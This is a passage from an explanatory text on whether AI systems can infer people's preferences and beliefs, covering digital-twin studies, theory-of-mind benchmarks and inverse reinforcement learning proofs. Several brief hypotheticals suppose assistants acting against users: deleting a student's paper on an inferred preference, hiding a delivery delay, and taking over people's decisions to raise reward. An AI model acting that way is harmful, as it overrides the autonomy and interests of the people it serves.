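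In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested whether twins could replace some of the people in a study. Their twins often reproduced the average human effect but contained little information about who differed from it, which researchers would need in order to survey fewer people. Matching the average is no evidence that any twin resembles its own person, because the average would stay the same if the twins' answers were shuffled among the participants. Newer models and fuller descriptions did not reliably reduce the number of real people needed, even in a study about party politics, which Wang and colleagues added because personal information should have been especially useful there.

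Two other studies from late 2026 found similar limits. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave models a person's Facebook posts and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire as that person. Having the posts did not consistently improve the models' answers, and adding more posts did not reliably help. The models did worst with people whose scores were very high or very low, for whom a personal forecast would be most useful. The study used old models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may do better.

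Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, had 36 models simulate the same 300 imaginary employees over six working days. Most models recovered the direction of well-known relationships, such as more conscientious employees being more engaged in their work. But they did not reproduce how one person's states rise and fall together from day to day. Fisher and colleagues found the same gap between groups and individuals. Published psychology mostly compares people with one another, so a model trained on it may correctly predict that tired people order more takeaways, but not whether a particular customer orders more when tired.

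For now, a company can reasonably use simulated people to get a first estimate of averages, if it checks the important ones with real people. It should not use a twin's answers in place of a particular customer's, especially if that customer is unusual.

### Unpredictable or only unrecorded

The twins' failures do not show that individuals are unpredictable. For the data with repeated answers, Ahn and colleagues also tried a *ridge regression*, a standard statistical method that gives each item in a person's record a weight and adds up the results. It used the same records as the twins and explained 15.35 per cent of the variance in deviations. Putting their figures together gives a rough account of where the rest went:

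| Part of people's deviations from the average | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Noise, which changed within four weeks | 39% |
| Stable, and predicted by the twin | 5% |
| Stable, and predicted only by the regression | 10% |
| Stable, and predicted by neither | 46% |

The regression had an advantage because it learned from other participants' answers to each question, but the third row still shows that the records contained information the twin did not use. The fourth row is harder to interpret, because most of it may be missing from the records, as Lola's neighbour was, or some of it may be there in a form neither method could use. But people gave the same answers a month later, so they were not random, and the simplest way to predict them was to use what each person had said before.

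Even the noise may be partly predictable. It is whatever changed between two occasions, which could include a bad night's sleep or an argument that morning. An assistant that talks to the customer every day might learn about such events, which a survey four weeks earlier could not have recorded.

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SYN-DIGITS*, found a way to predict individuals' film ratings more accurately. They gave a language model 500 people's ratings of some films and had it rate 250 others as each person would. The ratings from these simulated people, or twins, had an average correlation of 0.35 with the real ones. Adding the person's real ratings of the other 249 films to the model's instructions raised the correlation to 0.41. The researchers then measured how the twins' ratings of one film depended on their ratings of the rest, and applied that formula to each person's real ratings,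 which raised the correlation to 0.52. This explained about 27 per cent of the variance, compared with about 12 per cent for the original twins. Although the twins were poor copies of individuals, their ratings reflected which tastes go together, and this helped predict a person's rating of one film from their real ratings of the others.

This is a reason for our assistant to ask the customer rather than guess from a profile, and to keep the answers. When it faces a new question, such as whether the customer would mind a reminder on a Friday, the best it can do is reason from the most similar things the customer has said or done. A stable answer also doesn't have to reflect a stable preference. The participants saw the same wording both times, and the betting experiments showed that people can consistently give one answer when they choose and another when they name a price. A customer's rating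 of curry at about 80 every month shows how they answer that question, but it may not show what they would want on Friday night.

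## Tests of whether AI systems can read beliefs and intentions

A flatmate can often tell what a customer's Friday order means without asking, by working out what the customer wants and believes. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for this ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people and use them to predict their actions. Children acquire it without studying psychology, so an AI system might also acquire it without a scientific theory of the mind.

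### Working backwards from a choice

In 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum described this kind of reasoning as *inverse planning*. An observer assumes that the other person acts sensibly on their beliefs, predicts what that person would probably do under each possible goal, and compares the predictions with what the person did.

Suppose a customer can order curry, which takes 40 minutes, or pizza, which takes 20. The customer either craves curry or just wants to eat soon, and the observer starts by giving these goals probabilities of 40 and 60 per cent. Someone who craves curry values it at 3 and pizza at 1, while someone in a hurry has the opposite values. With the formula for choice shares used for gambles (and *η* set to 1), a person who craves curry orders it with probability 0.88, and a person in a hurry orders it with probability 0.12. The customer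 orders curry. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they crave it rises to

(0.4 × 0.88)/(0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.12) = 0.83.

But a customer who thinks the pizza place is closed will order curry whatever their goal, so the order reveals nothing about it.

| What the customer thinks about the pizza place | Probability that they crave curry |
|---|---|
| It is open | 83% |
| The observer thinks "open" and "closed" equally likely | 53% |
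| It is closed | 40% |

An observer who is wrong about the customer's beliefs can therefore misread their goal as well.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which Jern and colleagues compared inverse planning with human judgement. Participants saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Taking that sweet is good evidence of a liking for it if the chooser turned down two others, but not if nothing else was on offer. The rankings from inverse planning had a correlation of 0.98 with the participants' rankings. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on the version of the model. Inverse planning therefore describes very well how people interpret simple choices.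 The experiment did not measure what the choosers really liked, so it could not show whether the participants' interpretations were right.

### The false-belief test and the early dispute

Psychologists usually test for theory of mind with a story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who says "in the box" is answering from their own knowledge instead of Sally's. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022) reports that children begin to understand false beliefs at three or four, but that the ability is not fully stable until five or six. Children can act on what someone wants much earlier. In one experiment, an adult dropped a marker without noticing and then searched for it, and infants of 12 to 18 months pointed to it or fetched it.

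Language models have read many versions of the Sally story, so a model that passes the test may just be repeating the usual answer. To reduce this risk, Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

Tomer Ullman found that GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tests but failed after small changes to the stories. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. His finding is compatible with the one about GPT-4, since GPT-3.5 was an older and weaker model, but it is a good reason to distrust a pass on a familiar story.

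James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on five kinds of test in 2024. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding hints and false beliefs, but worse at noticing when a character had accidentally said something hurtful. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could make the right inference but tended not to commit to it.

### What newer models can do

The older tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of multiple-choice task. On the established kinds, average accuracy on most questions was between 90 and 100 per cent. The newer kinds were much harder, and the models were worst at working out what another person can perceive. Their median score there was about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four answers.

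On at least one classic problem, a model now avoids a mistake that people make. Adults who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that someone with a false belief about its location will look there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 showed no such bias in an experiment reported in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It gave an almost 100 per cent chance that the character would look where they believed the object was.

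Beliefs about beliefs are harder. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four people watched the cake's last move together, the answer is where it went, so the question is easier than it looks. In one widely used test, only 2.5 per cent of the questions with four layers of belief required tracking four separate events.

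A study by You and colleagues therefore used stories in which a different event settles each layer. GPT-6 Sol answered 92 per cent of the one-layer questions correctly but only 32.5 per cent of the four-layer ones. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 69.5 to 16 per cent. People answered only about 9 per cent of the four- and five-layer questions correctly, but they could not reread the stories, and the human study used only three of them.

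The models' main difficulty was combining the facts. When You and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol list who saw or heard what in each story, and an ordinary program worked out the answer from the list, accuracy on four-layer questions was 76 per cent. It was 42 per cent when GPT-6 Sol reasoned through the same questions step by step by itself. A takeaway assistant will rarely need four layers, but it may need two, for instance if the customer thinks the assistant has forgotten Monday's resolution.

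Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested whether models can act on what someone else knows. Two players must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a baker, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "flour", "scalpel", "gloves" and "house". If both know each other's job, "gloves" is a sensible choice because it suits both. If only the baker knows the other's job, the baker should choose "scalpel", since the surgeon has no reason to think of flour. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated nearly every time in both situations. Most of the other 13 models, nearly all of them small, coordinated 20 to 30 per cent of the time in the second. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini had trouble unless prompted to consider what the other player knew.

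Models can also act to change what others believe. In an experiment reported in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), the player moved people and objects between rooms to give a character a particular belief, either true or false. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its results varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a hospital. All six models and the human participants were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. A takeaway assistant could use this skill to make sure a customer sees a delivery delay before ordering, or to keep them from seeing it.

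### Stating a belief and using it

A model may correctly answer a question about what a character knows, but fail to use that answer when predicting what the character will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the till. The researchers asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, after telling the model that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

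| Model | What the character knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o's score of 15 per cent is much worse than guessing, so it was making the same mistake repeatedly. It apparently judged Mary by what the reader knows. GPT-5 made this mistake less often but still scored below chance, although it had shown no curse of knowledge on the classic problem.

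Asking the model to think step by step helped only a little. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox but cannot see the venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Reminding the model of its own answer about what the character knew worked better, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67 to 97 per cent on predicting what people will do and from 25 to 84 per cent on judging whether that behaviour was reasonable. With the same reminder, GPT-4o reached only 42 per cent on the judgement question.

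*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found that reminders also helped three smaller models. Other remedies had side effects. For example, giving Llama 3.1 8B a solved example raised its score on predicting what people will do from 29 to 66 per cent, but lowered its score on judging whether the action was reasonable from 26 to 14 per cent.

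The newest model Gu and colleagues tested was GPT-5. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) later gave 891 of the SimpleToM questions to GPT-5.6-Luna, which is not one of OpenAI's strongest models, and it got 49.7 per cent right across the different kinds of question. They also tested Jev, a model that chooses from a list of answers and gives each a probability. When Jev was at least 90 per cent confident, it was wrong on 35 per cent of the SimpleToM questions but only 2 per cent of those from another theory-of-mind test. An assistant's developer therefore can't rely on the model's confidence to tell when it has misread someone.

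Models are not always better at stating what others believe than at acting on it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models working together in a simulated house, where each had private information and could send few messages. On the harder tasks, Gemini-Pro correctly answered 63 per cent of questions about its partners' knowledge but succeeded in only 7 per cent of attempts at the tasks themselves. On the standard tasks, it answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly and succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts. The researchers had generated the harder tasks mostly from examples that models had failed, which makes the gap on those tasks look larger than it would in an ordinary sample.

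### Expecting people to be too rational

The characters in these tests' stories act sensibly and make mistakes only because they lack information. Real people also choose badly when they have all the facts. Liu and colleagues tested whether models allow for this, using 9,831 choices between gambles from the choices13k collection. They described each pair of gambles to five models and asked which one a person would choose. The table gives the results when the models reasoned step by step. The right-hand column compares each set of predictions with the rule that people always take the gamble with the higher expected value.

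| Source of the choices | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

GPT-4o's predictions were much closer to the expected-value rule than people's real choices were. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to people's real choices.

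The difference between 0.94 and 0.48 somewhat exaggerates the error. With step-by-step reasoning, the models gave one answer per pair of gambles, as the expected-value rule does, but the human figure is the share of people who chose a gamble. A share such as 60 per cent cannot closely match a yes-or-no rule, even if the majority follows it. GPT-4o also predicted people's choices better than the rule did, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.48, so its predictions captured some of the ways people depart from expected value.

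Liu and colleagues then gave the models the 47 choices from the experiment with sweets. A model compared two choices at a time, and the researchers combined the results into a ranking. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for the sweets and 0.87 for the electric shocks. People interpret a stranger's choices as if the stranger were rational, even though they often choose irrationally themselves. GPT-4o's rankings were close to people's because it interpreted the choices in the same way.

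Nobody had programmed inverse planning into GPT-4o, so a system can learn to interpret simple choices much as people do without being given a theory. It can also learn people's mistakes. In the pizza example, the observer's 83 per cent is right only if the customer considered both options. If the customer taps one at random half the time, the figure should be 60 per cent. If a flatmate and an assistant both overlook this, they will agree with each other but both be overconfident.

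More recent studies have mostly examined what models choose for themselves rather than what they expect people to choose. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and found that those trained to reason tend to choose rationally, whether a problem describes outcomes as gains or losses. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also reports that such models maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. But Bini and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, and often rational ones on tasks about beliefs.

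In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was almost as rational when choosing as a participant (0.90) as when predicting a participant's choices (0.94). Newer reasoning models may therefore still predict that people will choose more rationally than they do, but the models' own choices don't establish this. Marantz and Plonsky's results with GPT-4o suggest that training on people's real choices can reduce the problem.

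Agreement on 47 choices between sweets is also weak evidence of agreement on other kinds of judgement. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, including how people assign blame, read emotions and predict moving objects. In the experiments that used text, the best model explained 59 per cent of the variance in people's average answers, while answers from one half of the participants explained 93 per cent of the variance in the other half's. For videos, the figures were 43 and 92 per cent. Larger and newer models did better, but models were improving more slowly on these experiments than in mathematics and coding.

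### Vague and mistaken requests

People often leave an assistant to work out what they mean. Tong and colleagues mention a remark about the temperature of a room that is really a request to close the window. Most models scored between 80 and 95 per cent on their questions about indirect meanings, which were multiple choice with one correct answer out of four. But a customer who types "something light tonight" might mean a small portion, less oil or a low price, and the assistant has to think of these possibilities itself.

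The assistant also has to decide whether to ask the customer what they want. If delivering the wrong dinner is ten times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, the assistant should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10 per cent. An assistant that is 83 per cent sure the customer wants curry should therefore ask, provided the answer would settle the matter. A model that is often wrong when it is 90 per cent confident, as Jev was on SimpleToM, will ask too rarely.

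People sometimes request things because of a false belief. Suppose a customer who dislikes peanuts orders their usual curry, unaware that the restaurant has started adding peanuts to it. The assistant has to recognize that the customer probably doesn't know about the change, and not infer that they now like peanuts. SimpleToM tests similar reasoning, but the model takes no part in the situations it is asked about, whereas an assistant can tell the customer about the peanuts and let them choose again.

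Testing whether an AI system can work out what someone means by a vague request is harder than testing whether it can track false beliefs. In a false-belief test, the researcher decides what Sally knows. When a customer asks for "something light", only the customer can say what they meant, and their answer may be unreliable. In the experiments with swapped photographs, many people gave reasons for choices they had not made.

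## Proofs about recovering what people want from what they do

When customers cannot reliably say what they want, an assistant might still learn it from what they do. Engineers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. An inverse reinforcement learner looks for the reward function behind somebody's policy, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner is given a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Proofs alone can settle part of the question of whether this works.

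### Noisy rationality

To get from actions to rewards, a program needs a behavioural model. The simplest one is that people always take the best action, but a single lapse contradicts it. Many methods therefore assume *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people take better actions more often. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

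P(*a*) ∝ e^(*βQ*(*a*)),

where *Q*(*a*) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action *a*, including later rewards. With two options, this is the formula for choice shares used for gambles, with *β* in place of *η* as the measure of how consistently people choose.

Suppose curry is worth 3 to a customer, an omelette is worth 2, and *β* is 1. The customer orders curry with probability e³/(e³ + e²) = 0.73. Inverse reinforcement learning does this calculation in reverse. If the customer orders curry on nine Fridays in ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so *β* times the difference in value must be ln 9, about 2.2. With *β* set to 1, the estimate is that curry is worth 2.2 more than an omelette.

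That conclusion is sound only if the customer's mistakes are random. A customer who gives in to temptation on nine Fridays in ten produces the same data. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

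### Writing temptation into the model

Evans and colleagues tried to fix this by allowing for two human weaknesses in the behavioural model, false beliefs and a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, an outcome *d* days away counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience.

Hyperbolic discounting could explain why our customer wants one thing on Monday and another on Friday. Suppose that *k* is 1, that curry brings a reward of 10 on Friday evening, and that cooking brings a reward of 16 on Saturday, when the customer sees the money saved.

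| When the customer decides | Value of curry | Value of cooking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10/5 = 2.0 | 16/6 = 2.7 | Cook |
| Friday | 10/1 = 10 | 16/2 = 8 | Curry |

The rewards are the same on both days. A program that accounted for the discounting could infer that cooking is worth more to this customer, even if its data only showed them ordering curry.

Evans and colleagues tested their model on a diner in a small simulated town. The diner ended up eating doughnuts on two trips, but on a third took a long detour around a doughnut shop to reach a vegetarian café. Under a model that ignores temptation, the diner prefers doughnuts and the third trip is noise. The new model gave a 59 per cent probability that the diner prefers the café, because somebody who didn't find doughnuts tempting would have had no reason for the detour. When the researchers asked 50 people, 54 per cent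 chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The model therefore roughly matched the human judges, who were close to evenly split.

If there is a closed noodle shop on the longer route, the diner may instead have taken the detour to eat there, not knowing it was closed. The program can account for that possibility because its developers allowed for false beliefs in the model, but it cannot account for a weakness they left out.

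*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows how inferring what people want from what they do can go wrong. A student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but works late into the night and still misses the deadline because the estimate was too optimistic. A program that accounts for impatience but no other bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

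### Any behaviour fits any set of wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a program can't learn people's weaknesses and their wants together from behaviour alone. This matters because nobody can list every human weakness in advance.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy *π*, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and bad habits. To give the program that infers the reward function the best possible chance, they assume that it already knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The program then has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce that policy.

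For any policy *π* and any reward function *R*, some planner *p* gives *p*(*R*) = *π*. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce *π*.

Take a person who buys takeaway food every night. They may love takeaway, hate it or care only about stamp collecting, and in each case there is a planner that leads them to buy it. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three such accounts, which they call degenerate:

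| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: buys takeaway whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | They want nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for buying takeaway, 0 for anything else | They want exactly what they do |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for buying takeaway, 0 for anything else | They always do what they least want |

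A sensible account might be that the person enjoys takeaway, would rather save the money, and forgets every morning how tired they will be by evening. A second account reverses the sign of every reward and adds a planner that reverses the signs back before it plans. The two reversals cancel, so both accounts predict the same behaviour. But in the second account the person wants to be poorer and is bad at achieving it, and an assistant that believed this would work against what the person actually wants.

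Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling all the rewards, for example, does not change what a person prefers, and researchers can resolve some other doubts about a fully rational agent by watching it in more environments. More watching does not resolve the ambiguity in the theorem, because the program is already given what the person would do in every situation. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, that the problem remains even with unlimited data. Shah and colleagues cite both the essay and the theorem, and explain that a program can always account for an action by adding either a want or a planning bias to its model of the person.

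Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever an assistant does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall under some reward function that fits the evidence.

### Why the simplest account doesn't help

The indifferent planner looks like a cheat, and scientists normally deal with such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four steps:

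1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that produce the person's policy. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns them into a program for the policy.
2. A few more instructions turn a program for the policy into any of the degenerate accounts. For the greedy one, they are "reward whatever the policy does with 1 and everything else with 0".
3. Each degenerate account is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest account there is.
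4. The reversed account only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so the two are about equally simple.

These steps do not prove that the degenerate accounts are simpler than the sensible one. That would require the sensible account to be much longer than the shortest possible one, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. If the sensible account were the simplest of all, we could find it by preferring simpler accounts.

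Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons for their conjecture. First, a sensible account has to include the exact strength of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number moves a particular person's valuation of chocolate. Second, it depends on judgements about what is rational, and people disagree about those. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another, people disagreed about which answers to the Allais problem were rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Third, people have looked for a simple rule for centuries without finding one. I give this reason the least weight, because a short rule can still be hard to find, and they call it indicative rather than a proof.

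The proof also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible account is the single character "0" and every other account is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, although there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Designing such a language does little to help a developer get around the proof, because they would need to know the sensible account already to make it short.

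A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as "about equally simple". Suppose a program halves an account's probability for every extra bit of length. An account that is 20 bits shorter than another is then about a million times more probable, and the two minus signs in the reversed account might add that many bits. So a preference for simplicity may strongly favour the sensible account over its reversal. But the reversed account could be shorter in a different language, so the result would depend on the language rather than the person.

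Other ways of measuring simplicity have similar problems. A commenter on Armstrong's post about the theorem on the forum LessWrong suggested requiring that the planner run quickly. The greedy account is slow because it has to run the whole policy once for every action the person might take. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the indifferent planner is as fast as the policy, and that a greedy planner able to read the reward function's code could take a shortcut. In a note introducing the post, Rohin Shah says the proof does not clearly extend to the methods used in machine learning to favour simple models, but he thinks they would probably fail too.

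### What speech and brain data add

The theorem still applies when a customer tells the assistant what they want. A policy covers everything a person would do, including what they would say, so the program in the theorem already has the customer's answer to any question. In the greedy account, the customer says "help me stop buying takeaway" because saying it is rewarding, and then buys takeaway because that is rewarding too. Treating the sentence as evidence of a wish to stop requires assuming that people tend to mean what they say in such conversations.

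Armstrong illustrates this with an alien who studies humans and decides that they are sincere only when they speak in public and with strong emotion. People try to correct her by explaining things calmly in private, but she takes this for politeness. One critic suggested that she look for facts people have a motive to lie about and check which kind of statement is more accurate. She could use receipts to check how many curries somebody bought last month, but she would have no similar way to check whether they wish they had bought fewer.

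Brain data could add information that behaviour lacks, because different mental processes can produce the same action. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a poker hand that Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice may stay in because she wants to win money and has calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the cards he needs. Both motives lead her to stay in, but an observer who could read her reasoning step by step would see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob.

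The observer would still need to know which part of the process represents "chance of winning", and nothing in a brain is labelled. Neuroscientists work out what brain activity represents partly by comparing it with what people say and do, which again requires an assumption about how speech and action relate to wants.

### The assumptions people share

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. In the experiment with sweets and electric shocks, for example, participants' rankings closely followed a single model of how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that people cannot have learned them from observation alone. Davidson had already reached a similar view through a different argument, that we can attribute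 beliefs and desires to someone only by assuming that they mostly make sense.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation we put on them rather than a fact about the world. Humans find one interpretation natural because evolution gave them a similar capacity for empathy. A superintelligent AI without that capacity could predict people perfectly "and still conclude that humans are fully rational", and Armstrong thinks the AI would not be wrong.

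The commenter Veedrac objected that preferring a happy life to one of pure agony is as much a fact as anything else, and compared preferences to temperature. We can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, and we can't tell from the numbers alone which scale to use, but some things really are hotter than others. Similarly, a proof that many reward functions fit a person's behaviour might show only that reward functions are a poor notation for preferences.

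I think the two positions are more compatible than they look, because the theorem is about what an observer can derive from behaviour, while Veedrac's claim is about whether there are any preferences to find. The analogy has a weak point, though. We can tell which of two cups is hotter without choosing a scale, by putting an ice cube in each, but nobody has proposed an equally neutral test for which of two dinners a person really prefers.

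Readers of Armstrong's earlier post raised a more practical objection. One argued that having used a knife that morning to make a sandwich, rather than to stab themselves, was enough to rule out the accounts in which people pursue the opposite of what they want, and that a few more obvious examples would rule out many others. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but that a great many wrong ones would remain, and that nobody had spelled out the "obvious" assumptions in enough detail to make the method work. By then both accepted that a program needs assumptions and disagreed only about how many, which the theorem doesn't settle.

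Language models may be an easy source of these normative assumptions. GPT-4o, which ranked the choices between sweets almost exactly as people did, presumably picked them up from text in which people explain one another's behaviour. The theorem still holds, because a developer who uses such a model has decided to trust human judgements about what people want. But it is less of an obstacle in practice than it first appears, although the model also reproduces people's mistakes.

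Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even an assistant with a correct account of what a person wants, and of how bad they are at getting it, could earn them more reward by taking their decisions away from them. Their mathematics has no term for a person's interest in running their own life, so a developer who thinks that interest matters has to add it separately.

### Learning biases from examples

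Shah and colleagues tested how well a program that makes a few modest assumptions can infer what agents want. They simulated agents searching a grid for rewards. Some were rational and others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted, and half of them also acted with random noise. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned and used it to infer the rewards.

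All the methods assumed that an agent plans the same way on every grid. One first learned how the agents planned by using 7,000 grids for which it was given the rewards. Another was given no rewards but started from the assumption that the agents were close to rational. The researchers scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the rewards the method had inferred.

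| What the program assumed about the agents | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| They are perfectly rational | 67% |
| They are noisily rational | 80% |
| Nothing, but it knew the rewards on some grids | 90% |
| They are close to rational, with biases to be learned | 86% |
| Nothing, and it knew no rewards | 3% |

The theorem would lead us to expect the result in the last row, where the program learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted. Yet that program was the best at predicting what they would do. On new grids it correctly predicted 72 per cent of the rational agent's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the program that started from near-rationality. A developer who judged the programs only by their predictions would therefore have chosen it.

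Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but using a neural network made the results worse. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation, the share for the rational agent rose from about 87 to 98 per cent. They concluded that, at least for now, developers should combine learning with what psychologists already know about biases.

The third row suggests a use for laboratory experiments. Participants in many experiments are told what their goal is, so a program could learn how people fall short of a known goal, then apply what it learned to customers whose goals it doesn't know. This works only if people have the same biases in the experiments as they do as customers. The research on gambles gives reason to doubt that, since loss aversion seemed to depend on the kind of choice people faced.

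### How wrong the model can be

Any behavioural model of a real person will be at least slightly wrong, so developers need to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate worked this out in 2023 for the most common models in inverse reinforcement learning. They counted an error as harmless if the program would still rank all possible policies in the right order.

An error in the noise level *β* is harmless in this sense. With *β* set to 1, the difference in value for the customer who orders curry nine times in ten was 2.2. If *β* is really 2, the difference is only 1.1, but curry still comes first, and all the other differences are halved too. Even if a customer's carelessness varies from one situation to another, the program can identify the best policy as long as the best action is always the most frequent one, though it may put the other policies in the wrong order. Our Friday customer may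 not meet that condition, because their most frequent action could be the one they regret.

An error in the discount rate can mislead the program badly. Suppose a customer can shop for groceries today and cook tomorrow, or do neither. Shopping costs them 8, cooking is worth 10, and they count tomorrow's rewards at 0.9 of their value. Shopping is therefore worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1, and doing neither is worth 0, so they usually shop. A program that believes the discount is 0.95 will accept any pair of numbers that also comes to 1 by its own reckoning, such as these:

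| Inferred cost of shopping | Inferred value of cooking | Total at 0.95 (assumed) | Total at 0.9 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.47 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 94 | 100 | 1.0 | −4.0 |

Both rows fit everything the customer does. With the first, the program would still advise them to shop. With the second, an assistant that later learned the true discount would tell them to stop, the opposite of what they want.

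In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that any error in the discount rate, however small, can leave the inferred rewards no closer to the true ones than a reward function picked at random. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart, and if the discount rate is wrong at all, no program using one of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had expected a small error in the discount rate to cause a similarly small error in the inferred rewards.

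They proved the same for errors about how the world works. When a robot on a slippery floor tries to step right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. If it gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, a step to the right earns 1 on average. A second robot that gets 1 for all three moves earns the same average, so it behaves the same way, and a program watching them can't tell them apart. But on a dry floor, where every step goes straight, a step to the right earns the first robot −1 and the second 1, so only the second has a reason to take it.

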